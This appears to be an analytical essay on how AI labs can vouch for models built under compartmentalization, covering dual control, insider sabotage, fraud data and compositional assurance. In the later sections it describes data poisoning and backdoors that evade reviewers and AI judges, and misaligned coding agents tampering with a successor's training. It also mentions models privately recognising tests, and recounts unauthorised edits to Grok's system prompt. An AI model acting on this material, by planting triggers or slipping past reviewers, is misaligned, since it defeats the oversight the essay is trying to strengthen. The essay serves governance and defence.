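A newer model made a large difference on some jobs and none on another. The table gives the team's average ethics score minus the single agent's.

| Jobs | With Claude Opus 4.1 | With Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

Shen and colleagues also found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent one with two OpenAI models. The effect therefore occurs in some systems, but dividing work doesn't always produce it.

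The experiment's results carry over to human teams only loosely. The experiment divided tasks but didn't forbid the agents to share what they knew. The researchers tested 90 versions of the consultancy, and changing which agents could email each other made little difference. This suggests that narrow responsibility caused the damage, and a lab could have that problem even if all its staff could read every file. People also bring knowledge and scruples to a job that don't depend on their instructions, and they can worry about something overnight and raise it again the next day. The single agent also has no human counterpart, since one person can't build a frontier model. The results apply more directly to labs that hand parts of development to teams of AI agents. Such a lab would be unwise to assume that a well-behaved model will still behave well when many copies each do part of the work.

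### The few who see everything

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about who remains inside the last compartment. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he considers a lab that has built AGI, which he defines as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the lab to keep it secret for months. Only its leaders, its security staff and a few teams in an internal silo would know what the latest systems could do.

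A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to dismiss. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that this group believes is aligned. If the system turned out to be aligned, the same few people would hold unprecedented power, and he expects even well-meaning ones to be tempted to abuse it.

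Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has similar concerns about models that a lab uses internally before release or never releases. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that restricting such a model to selected teams could reduce the risk from unchecked use, but add that it may also limit oversight of what those teams do with it. In their most alarming scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. Corporate abuse normally requires many people to cooperate and leaves a paper trail, but with a capable enough AI, the group might need few accomplices and could eventually threaten an elected government.

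Stix and colleagues also mention that an insider could alter the training of future models to keep them loyal to that person. If the only people cleared to examine a model are also the people best placed to corrupt it, their signed claim that nobody inserted anything is very weak evidence.

Both works are forecasts. They are mainly about who may use a model or know what it can do, whereas compartments like those RAND describes limit who knows how it was made. A lab could let every employee use a model even if only fifty of them knew how it was made. If the rule against holding several top compartments applied to executives too, strict division could even prevent an inner circle, but it would also leave nobody able to judge the whole model.

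Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically passed between a lab developing a new capability and announcing it. Buck thinks competition now pushes labs to release models soon after finishing and testing them, and notes that California requires reports every three months on the risks of models used internally. He expects the leading lab to become more secretive if it pulls clearly ahead, which is when Kokotajlo's worry would matter most.

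### Summaries and spies

People on the security side can reply that compartments needn't block safety information, because a team can write down what others need to know without revealing its methods. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which labs give people different levels of access according to need and share information about a model's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and government agencies.

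Oak Ridge partly supports the reply. Its staff needed to know about neutrons, but they could probably have run the plant safely without knowing the bomb's design. On this reading, the Army was right to have a boundary and drew it in the wrong place. However, the Army had drawn it using the best understanding it had, and discovered the mistake only because Segrè crossed it. NASA's reviewers had plenty of honest summaries and still let the shuttle fly. A lab that relies on summaries therefore also needs a few people who are free to go in and look at the work for themselves.

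How much safety staff lose also depends on what the lab hides. Buck considers secrets about architecture and algorithms the least important kind of inside knowledge for someone trying to make AI go well. He can't name a publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, that matters for understanding alignment. He does think the way labs combine safety training with capabilities training might matter a good deal. That suggests a lab could keep its most valuable efficiency tricks secret with fairly little loss of safety, provided it opened its post-training to the people who check it. But Buck is asking what helps a researcher understand AI risk in general. Someone looking for a backdoor in a particular model might also need the details he considers least important.

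The other reply is that whatever helps an honest reviewer also helps a spy. Klaus Fuchs, a good friend of Feynman's at Los Alamos, was a trusted physicist inside the most secret site, the sort of person people would have wanted on a safety review. Investigators later identified him as a spy. Each additional reader could also turn out to be one.

Kokotajlo concedes that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner. He once opposed it because he thought it would intensify the race between developers, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to find out what American labs are doing whether or not the public does, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress still didn't know about it. This argument is reasonable for a rival with a first-rate intelligence service, but less convincing for a smaller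 competitor that can't steal the information and would benefit from its publication.

His proposals are more moderate than the word "openness" suggests. He wants labs to publish their best internal test scores and a safety case, to let employees criticise that case in public, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models in internal use. He doesn't ask them to publish training recipes or weights. A lab could accept most of this and keep its compartments, though a convincing safety case might have to reveal some of how the lab trained the model.

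## The case that vouching never needed one person who understands everything

On a third view, nobody has ever understood a whole frontier model, even in a lab without compartments. Large teams of specialists build these models, and even someone who could read every file couldn't explain much of what the finished model does. If so, the complaint against compartments is weaker, because they haven't taken away anyone's complete understanding, and people who vouched for earlier models must have relied on something else.

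### Ninety-nine authors and 47 events

The philosophical argument comes from John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which is about science and everyday belief rather than secrecy. Many philosophers assumed that believing something rationally requires having evidence for it. Hardwig replied that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence himself, and that nobody has time to collect the evidence for everything they believe. He also doubted he could ever follow the case for relativity, because he had been unable to master freshman calculus.

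He proposed that a person B can rationally believe a claim if B has good reason to think that another person, A, has good reason to believe it. B's evidence is that A carried out the necessary inquiry, which doesn't strengthen the case for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on one another must therefore end with someone who has evidence for the claim.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper in which 99 authors measured how often a beam of photons produced "charmed" particles, which decay almost at once. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him how the team worked. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, which went through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47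 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. One person would have needed about 160 years to do this much, not counting the other four groups' analysis.

Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists couldn't have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

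Hardwig reduces the structure of such work to five people and four claims, m, n, o and p, where p is the final result:

- A knows m.
- B knows n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that if both are true, so is p.
- E knows that D knows p.

Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between two accounts of who knows the result. Perhaps D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and maybe without fully understanding it. Or perhaps only the community of five knows it, in which case D can say "we know" but not "I know". A third option is to deny that such research produces knowledge, but he finds this unattractive because it would mean that much of modern science isn't knowledge.

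An executive who signs for a model is in E's position. On the first account, the executive can truthfully make the claim personally, and on the second, only on behalf of the lab. Neither account requires the executive to understand the whole model. But C and D, besides trusting their colleagues, each know a connection, an "if … then", between other people's results. Nobody at Oak Ridge knew such a connection until Segrè's visit. On Hardwig's argument, a signatory can do without most of the evidence, but somebody still has to know how the results connect.

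### Who answers for a shared result

Medical journals have had trouble deciding who can answer for a large study. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets the usual rules, requires each author to be accountable for all aspects of the work. This means ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved.

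Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, considers two readings of this rule. If an author must be able to answer for the whole paper's accuracy, often nobody qualifies, because no one understands both the overall contribution and how each component supports it. If an author need only be able to have any part checked, Levy considers the rule too weak, since a research coordinator who contributed no ideas could satisfy it. One of his suggestions is to make each author accountable only for their own contribution.

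That would suit a compartmentalized lab, where the data team could answer for the data and the safeguards team for the filters. But nobody would answer for how the filters perform on a model trained on that data. The reading that Levy considers too weak for authorship seems better suited to a signatory, who claims no credit for the ideas. Someone who can have any part of the work checked and act on the findings has a sound basis for signing, even without understanding most of the work.

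Hiller and Randall go further than Hardwig. In *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, they argue that a group can know something that none of its members is aware of, as long as its people and devices work together properly for the group's purposes. Their example is the USS Palau, a US Navy ship. Before GPS, a team of eight fixed the ship's position every three minutes when approaching port, as Faulkner (2022) recounts in *Collective and extended knowledge*. On Hiller and Randall's account, the crew as a whole knew where the ship was, although no single member did.

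They also discuss an objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. She imagines a UN commission whose 47 members separately enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and sends this result to a newspaper, without any member being aware of it. If the members then voted on more funding for programmes for Latinos, they would see no reason to approve it, so the commission's supposed knowledge would not influence its decision. Lackey therefore holds that a group has a justified belief only if some of the members responsible for its beliefs hold that belief themselves.

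Hiller and Randall answer that the commission could agree beforehand to let the computer's result settle the vote. A lab could similarly block any release automatically if it fails a certain test. Such a rule works when someone has anticipated the problem. It would not have helped the Army at Oak Ridge, which had not anticipated the danger from water. For vouching, Lackey's requirement is safer, because a signatory has to be able to give reasons when someone challenges the claim. Blame also tends to fall on individuals. In *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’* (2022), Sprevak reports K. Brad Wray's argument that when a scientific team commits malpractice, responsibility generally goes to particular researchers.

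### What full access to a model would explain

The third view has an argument about neural networks that doesn't apply to Hardwig's physicists. With enough time, a physicist could have traced a number in the paper back through the analysis, but someone with a model's weights and all the code for training and running it still couldn't explain most of its answers. The code describes how to adjust the weights and calculate with them, but no engineer chose the individual weights or wrote down what they do. As the model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results, and these mean nothing to a human reader in raw form.

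Developers are fairly open about not fully understanding their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", in an essay quoted by SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026). Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction over the past year. The team had long aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but it had turned toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. One reason was that models may now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic evidently can't rely on having full understanding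 soon, though the change doesn't mean that it is impossible.

Partial explanations are improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method helped reveal cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

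Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is more optimistic. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, in models with up to trillions of weights. In an older image model called InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were. If this holds for frontier language models, the argument from opacity will weaken. But knowing what each neuron responds to is not yet enough to predict what the whole model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

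So the third view is right that abolishing compartments wouldn't produce a person who understands the model. But compartments still matter, because they restrict access to the history of the model's data and training. A reviewer who can read a conventional program may not need to know how it was written. Reading a finished neural network reveals much less, so its history is more valuable as evidence.

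### When nobody is allowed to check

Hardwig's physicists could question each other. A few of them drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue over how they had analysed the data. Hardwig thought bias and bad faith mattered less among peers than between experts and the public, because peers "will be found out". That requires peers to be able to examine one another's work. When compartments prevent this, a specialist has to defer to others as a layperson would. For example, Dr. Chen, RAND's imaginary data researcher, could probably have understood the training recipe, but above the lowest security level she had to trust someone else's summary.

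According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 and argued that people who rely on an expert also need that expert not to be misled about the limits of the expert's own knowledge. This is hard to ensure when teams don't know what others do with their work.

Compartments can also keep counter-evidence from the team that needs it. Carter argues in *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat* that if contrary evidence can destroy an individual's knowledge, it should be able to destroy a group's too. This includes evidence that someone formed a belief unreliably. Suppose a post-training team finds that its scoring program has been rewarding answers that merely sound cautious. If a safety team's tests used the same program, this finding would undermine the team's confidence in them. But if neither team may discuss its methods with the other, the safety team could go on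 sincerely reporting a conclusion that its colleagues have reason to doubt.

A case from medicine shows how much it can matter when a check is barred. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of more than 96,000 COVID-19 patients that linked the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. According to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*, the World Health Organization paused recruitment to part of a trial in response, and more than 100 clinicians and scientists called for independent validation. Surgisphere, a company whose founder was one of the study's four authors, had supplied and analysed the data.

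The other three arranged an outside review. Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, citing client agreements and confidentiality, and the reviewers withdrew. The three then wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources". They had signed the paper relying on a colleague's company for the data, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on one another. They withdrew their names when they learned that nobody independent could check the data, without having to establish that the data were false.

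A lab is better placed than those authors, since its leaders can order a team to open its files. Medical editors now ask for similar access in advance. Journal Metrics, a blog, reports that the editors' January 2026 rules call for at least one academic author to have direct access to the main dataset, not just a summary, whenever academics work with outside partners.

Having nobody who understands everything only slightly weakens the claim that these are the files the lab meant to release, because a release manager can compare hashes without understanding what the files contain. The claim about inputs and steps also loses little, since each team can sign for its own step. The gap weakens the claim that the model behaves safely much more, but opening every compartment wouldn't solve that problem, because nobody could establish safe behavior by reading the weights and code.

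A ban on checking connections mainly threatens the claim about inputs and steps. Suppose the data team signs for a dataset and the pretraining team signs for a training run. Someone must be able to confirm that the run used that dataset. Comparing two hashes would do this while revealing almost nothing, so a lab has little reason to forbid it. It is harder to check whether the data team applied the filters it listed. Someone outside the team would have to look at the work, unless the lab can find a way to prove its training records are accurate without revealing them.

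The ban weakens the claim about safe behaviour less, because testers can examine the released combination without knowing its history. AI agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method could sometimes succeed on a test with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the model's training data. Knowing the history would still help testers decide what to look for.

The claim that nobody inserted anything has both problems. Nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading the weights, and a compartment may bar outsiders from the work where someone might have planted one. Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, and if that person is the saboteur, everyone else in the chain can be honest and careful and still sign a false statement.

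## Does requiring several people stop a dishonest insider?

A lab can limit what a saboteur can do alone by restricting what each person knows or by requiring a second person to approve each change. A small model with invented numbers shows that these measures protect against different threats.

### Five people at a table

Suppose five people build a model, and each has a 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. A corrupt person will steal the full recipe or tamper with the model if they can. If all five can read and change everything, one corrupt person can do either. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%.

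If each person has a compartment that nobody else can read, stealing the whole recipe takes all five people, and the chance that all five are corrupt is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion. A lone thief can still take a fifth of the recipe. The risk of tampering stays at 9.6%, because each person can still alter their own part, and one poisoned part may be enough to corrupt the finished model.

If the five sit around a table and each person's left-hand neighbour must approve their changes, tampering requires two corrupt people sitting side by side, and the risk falls to about 0.2%. If people can choose their own approvers, any two corrupt people can tamper, and the risk is about 0.4%.

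Split knowledge therefore protects secrets, and adding dual control also protects integrity. But the addition weakens secrecy, because approvers have to read what they approve. Each person then sees two compartments, so three thieves in the right positions could assemble the whole recipe. The chance of that is about 4 in 100,000, which is still tiny but more than ten thousand times higher than with split knowledge alone.

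| Arrangement | Theft of the whole recipe | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can read and change everything | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| One compartment each, no approvals | 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| Everyone can read everything, but a neighbour approves changes | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| One compartment each, and a neighbour reads and approves changes | 4 in 100,000 | 0.2% |

The low figures for tampering assume that people become corrupt independently and that an honest approver spots every bad change. If a corrupt employee can win over the approver 30% of the time, the risk of tampering in any one compartment rises from 0.04% to 0.6%. If instead honest approvers miss one bad change in ten, the risk for the whole table rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%. If they miss half, it rises to about 5%, which means the second signature only roughly halves the risk.

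### Two officials and a bribe

Economists have used laboratory bribery games to test the "four-eyes principle", the rule that two people must agree to a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran one with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could offer an official up to 12 units, worth five cents each, and the experimenter tripled whatever the official accepted. The official could then do the briber a favour, which earned the briber 16 units but cost the official 4 and the public 24. The public's loss fell either on other participants or on a donation to Doctors without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

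In some sessions, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed, they chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. If they didn't agree after that, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could veto it.

Corruption was more common with two officials than with one, although two who decided independently should have been harder to corrupt. With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received as much as a lone official would have, and 42% when they had to split the bribe. The two officials initially disagreed over about a third of the deals. Of those, 73% still ended in corruption when each received the full amount, and 53% when they split it.

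The chat messages help explain why the vetoes did so little. Of 132 statements, 56% were about how to keep the money coming, sometimes by refusing a small bribe to get a larger one next time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. Schikora concludes that two people were better than one at working out how to profit from the arrangement.

A student experiment gives a weaker illustration of how talking affects officials' decisions. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, had 177 participants at the University of Passau play for snacks. The experimenter tore up a sheet of blank paper for each corrupt deal to represent the harm it caused. Without a chat, each official accepted half the bribes, and both accepted 25% of the time, as expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5). With a 30-second chat beforehand, individual acceptance barely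 changed, at 52%, but both officials accepted 41% of the time because talking had brought their decisions into line.

Other results are mixed. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten points out that these pairs couldn't communicate, whereas groups could talk in Schikora's experiment and in one by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany, which also failed to show a benefit. The experiments differ in other ways too, so communication is only a plausible explanation for the different results.

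If it is the right one, a lab should assign approvers and rotate them instead of letting people ask a friend. But it can't sensibly forbid approvers to talk to the people whose changes they review, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a change needs to ask the person who made it.

Sharing responsibility may also make wrongdoing easier. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) gave 174 students in Nottingham the chance to accept a bribe or to embezzle money alone, with identical gains and losses for everyone. 59% would take the bribe and 50% would embezzle. However, 60% would embezzle in another version that spread smaller losses evenly over two victims, so having a partner had no larger an effect than changing who got hurt. In *Partners in Crime*, Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017) likewise found that two people acting together were willing to behave more antisocially.

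None of these percentages is a realistic estimate for an AI lab, because the participants risked almost nothing, while a saboteur risks prison. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people, found more joint dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies, and more when no third party suffered. It also found that group members' behaviour was correlated when they interacted repeatedly, as colleagues do.

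A more important difference is that Schikora's briber automatically paid both officials, whereas a real saboteur has to approach the approver, who may report them. These experiments are therefore better evidence about two colleagues who already share an interest in a bad change than about how easily a saboteur could recruit an accomplice. At an AI lab, that shared interest could be meeting a launch date rather than a bribe.

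### What fraud investigators find

For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) described 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people had enriched themselves by misusing an employer's resources. The members blamed a lack of internal controls for 33% of the cases. In another 19%, someone had overridden existing controls.

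| Number of culprits | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Almost half of the cases involved more than one person. In the five-person model, if at least one person is corrupt, the chance that another is too is 4%. The comparison is rough, because many of the organisations had far more than five people and only about half of the accomplices were fellow employees. Most of the others were suppliers and customers. But the gap is large enough that it looks wrong to assume each person's corruption is independent of the others'.

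ACFE's cases don't show that requiring two people fails half the time, because they include only frauds that were committed and discovered. They leave out any fraud that an employee abandoned for lack of an accomplice. Where two people must approve a payment, the frauds that succeed will tend to involve two people, so some of the collusion may reflect controls that stopped people acting alone. The larger losses are also ambiguous, since several culprits may be better at getting around controls, or big schemes may need more people.

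ACFE compared losses with and without 18 controls, but a two-person approval rule wasn't one of them. The nearest was management review. The median loss was $84,000 in organisations that had it and $186,000 in those that didn't. With surprise audits, the median loss was $74,000 instead of $149,000, and investigators typically found the fraud after 8 months instead of 16. With job rotation or compulsory holidays, the median loss was $65,000 instead of $128,000. Organisations that adopt such measures probably differ from others in many ways, so the controls may not account for all of the difference in losses.

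Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, far more than any other method, and over half of the tips came from employees. Strict compartments in a lab leave fewer colleagues in a position to notice wrongdoing and report it. Background checks are unlikely to make up for this, because 88% of those that employers ran on the eventual culprits found nothing.

Frauds were more serious when senior people committed them. Owners and executives were responsible for 16% of cases, with a median loss of $475,000, and their frauds typically lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for ordinary employees. Banerjee and Aarne have a similar worry about AI companies, where senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. The two-person rule offers little protection against a chief executive who can suspend it or dismiss the second person.

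### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards could backfire. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists the three problems that Sagan identified in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004): common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

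A common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Extra guards can introduce one because any of them might be working for the attacker, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. In the five-person model, doubling the number of people who can each act alone raises the risk of tampering from 9.6% to 18.3%. An extra approver is safer than an extra armed guard if the approver can block changes but not make them. But reviewers are usually engineers who make changes themselves, so a lab has to apply the approval rule to their changes as well.

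Social shirking means doing less because someone else is also responsible. An approver may assume that the author, who knows the work best, has checked it, while the author relies on the approver. Suppose one careful person would catch 80% of bad changes. If adding a colleague makes both less careful, so that each catches only 50%, together they will catch 75%, even if their misses are independent.

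Overcompensation means taking greater risks because one feels protected. For example, a lab might give a new employee access to training data sooner because someone else has to approve their changes.

Ghaffarzadegan added guards to a computer simulation of a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but not how often the problem occurs. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that a larger force might make guards feel less like valued members of a team, and cites interviews suggesting that this had happened at some plants. But Bunn points out that these arguments don't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. They are reasons to think carefully about the number, as Sagan accepts.

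By the same reasoning, a lab would be better off with one approver who has the time and knowledge to object than with many people who each click "approve".

### The changes to Grok's instructions

The best-known unauthorised changes to a deployed AI system were made to its system prompt. In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that its prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, believing it would help, and the company removed it.

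At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said publicly that the change had violated its policies and that whoever made it had circumvented its review process for prompts. It did not name the person.

The company announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

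The additional checks address the weakness most directly. Dual control requires software that blocks the release of a prompt without a second approval, because one employee can get around a review process that is only a custom. Publishing the prompt also helps, because anyone can read an instruction written in ordinary language. But outsiders still have to trust that Grok is running the published text, and publishing a model's weights would not let them spot tampering in the same way.

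In both cases, the public noticed the change quickly because Grok's answers or instructions were so odd. A saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would choose something subtler. The February employee apparently meant well, which suggests that an approver can be useful even without catching a spy, by telling a colleague that an idea is bad.

Requiring two people to approve changes would not have prevented every problem with Grok in 2025, because both can approve a harmful change in good faith if neither foresees its effects. In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update to code that fed into the chatbot, but did not describe the update as unauthorised.

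### What the second person can see

Tampering with post-training data is more worrying than tampering with a prompt, which is unusually easy to review. According to Banerjee and Aarne, attackers generally need inside access to poison post-training data, because most of it is private. They suspect that labs also vet it less thoroughly than the public web pages used in pretraining.

Some poisoned examples contain the trigger phrase in plain text, where an attentive approver could find it, but others don't. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced. In other research they cite, a model learned both a trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither.

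An approver could read every line of such data, find nothing wrong and sign honestly. This would meet the weaker official definition of dual control, which requires only two approvals, but not the stronger one, which requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect procedure. In the model, such an approver misses nearly every bad change of this kind, so the risk returns to nearly 9.6%.

Other attacks are much easier for the second person to catch. Banerjee and Aarne note that crude changes to a model's weights make its measured error jump compared with saved snapshots. If someone swaps in a different set of weights altogether, an approver can detect the swap by comparing hashes, which requires only a trustworthy record of the right hash.

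Reviewers also get to know the people whose work they approve, and an approval rule protects least against someone whose changes everybody is used to approving without a close check. The attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor spent a long time earning the trust of people on the software project before abusing it.

### When AI agents propose the changes

Software agents complicate the idea of a "second person". Banerjee and Aarne report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. They warn that a misaligned agent helping to build its successor would have many opportunities to tamper with the successor's training unless the lab had safeguards.

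If an employee tells an agent to write a change and then approves it, two parties have handled the change, but a dishonest employee could have asked for exactly what they wanted. To guard against human insiders, the lab needs approval from someone who didn't instruct the agent. The employee can still serve as a check on the agent, provided they have time to review its work. Someone who approves 100 changes in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each.

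To keep up, a lab might use another agent as the reviewer, but two copies of the same model are a poor substitute for two independent people. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the weights, both copies have it, and the copy that writes a change could include the trigger in what it submits for review. This is a nearly pure example of Sagan's common-mode error. A reviewer model from a different developer should help, but perhaps less than it seems, because both models may have learned from the same poisoned public web pages. The judge's failure in Phantom Transfer is another reason not to let an AI reviewer be the only approver of training data.

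Agents have some advantages as reviewers. They can read every change in full, don't get bored, and have no career to protect. A sensible arrangement might be for an agent to review every change and send anything unusual to a person outside the author's team, who would also check a random sample of the rest. How well this works depends on how many bad changes the agent lets through, which a lab can measure.

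### How a lab could find out

The most useful experiment would submit simulated harmful changes to a lab's real approval process. The changes would do no damage if released, and a safeguard would stop them from reaching users. A separate team would write them without telling the reviewers which ones they were. Some would alter a system prompt, some the training code and some the post-training data. The lab would then count how many the reviewers approved.

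The test wouldn't need a huge number of planted changes. If reviewers caught all 100 of a representative set, the lab could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 3% of changes like those. A different kind of attack would need its own test. The lab could also assign changes at random to compare reviewers who may read the whole compartment with those who see only a summary, and to compare human reviewers with AI agents. The first comparison would measure how much more tampering reviewers miss when secrecy limits what they can read, which can't be learned from the bribery experiments or ACFE's data.

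Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise similar exercises on a larger scale, in which intelligence agencies test the security of labs' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. A lab's managers would find it harder to influence an outside team than an internal one, but the outside team would need access to some of the secrets that compartments are meant to protect.

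Labs could also use their existing logs to count how many changes reached a released model without a second approval, how often someone used an emergency override, and how often authors chose their own approvers. The intrusion into OpenAI's shared repository did not show whether a reviewer would have caught a harmful change, because the researchers proposed only a harmless one.

Collusion is much harder to test. A lab could have an employee ask colleagues to approve something improper as a favour, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. This would show how many people bend the rules for someone they like, though probably not how many would knowingly join in sabotage. The test might also teach employees to distrust one another. Leib, who worked on the meta-analysis of joint dishonesty, suggests the gentler measure of forgiving people for their part in wrongdoing if they come forward.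 That would make every accomplice a greater risk to a saboteur.

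## Do checked parts add up to a checked model?

Even if every approver in a lab is honest, understands the work and catches every bad change, each has checked only part of the model. A signatory who collects their approvals still needs a reason to think that sound parts make a sound whole. Engineers call an argument from the parts to the whole compositional assurance. They verify each part against a stated contract, then show that the contracts together imply the property they want for the whole system.

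### When contracts add up

A contract specifies what a part needs from its surroundings (the assumption) and what the part delivers if that need is met (the guarantee). *Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) gives the general form, in which component A guarantees property p as long as its environment delivers q, and component B guarantees q as long as its environment delivers p. When engineers connect the two, each becomes the other's environment, and under certain technical conditions the combination guarantees both p and q.

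The conditions matter because the reasoning is circular. If A does nothing until B acts and B does nothing until A acts, both contracts hold and nothing happens. The usual fix is to reason one time step at a time. Suppose p and q are both true at the start, A keeps p true for one more step if q has held so far, and B does the same for q. Then both stay true at every step, because neither can be the first to fail.

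Aviation regulators have been wary of inferring that a whole system is safe from checks on its parts. The FAA, the US regulator, certifies whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers. In his 2007 slides, *Compositional Certification*, Rushby wrote that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed compositional assurance, because parts interact. He thinks reasoning from parts to wholes generally works for properties that need to hold most of the time, such as a laptop not freezing, but works less well for properties that must always hold, such as a laptop not catching fire.

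In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) uses Concorde's tyres to illustrate the difficulty. Their normal interfaces with the aircraft were mechanical, through the wheels, and thermal, through the heat they gave off after retracting. An engineer could have written a good contract for both, but a contract about weight and heat would not have covered the risk that a disintegrating tyre could puncture the fuel tanks in the wing.

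He concludes that certifying parts separately is infeasible in general but may be feasible for software on a shared aircraft computer. Doing so requires partitioning, which means the underlying system prevents a program, even one that has failed, from writing to another program's memory or using up its computing time. A faulty program can then harm the others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly. The contracts must also cover failure. For example, the software for a thrust reverser, which helps slow a plane after landing, may use readings from the engine controller, so it must do something safe if those readings stop or become corrupt. Finally, a fault in one part must not cause a worse fault in another.

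The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, a draft circular, describes how a manufacturer can earn credit for components one at a time. But it includes among its concerns a lack of assurance that independently verified items will behave as intended once they share a platform. The process it endorses therefore ends with checks on the assembled programs and on their integration into the aircraft.

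### One set of weights

Some claims about a model can be checked in parts and then combined. Matching hashes can link the data team's statement to the pretraining team's, and serving software and safety filters are ordinary programs that a lab can isolate from each other.

The weights are different because training adjusts all of them. Every team that contributes data or rewards is in effect writing to the same memory, which partitioning forbids. A team can guarantee what its dataset contains but has no reliable way to guarantee how training on it will affect everything the model has already learned.

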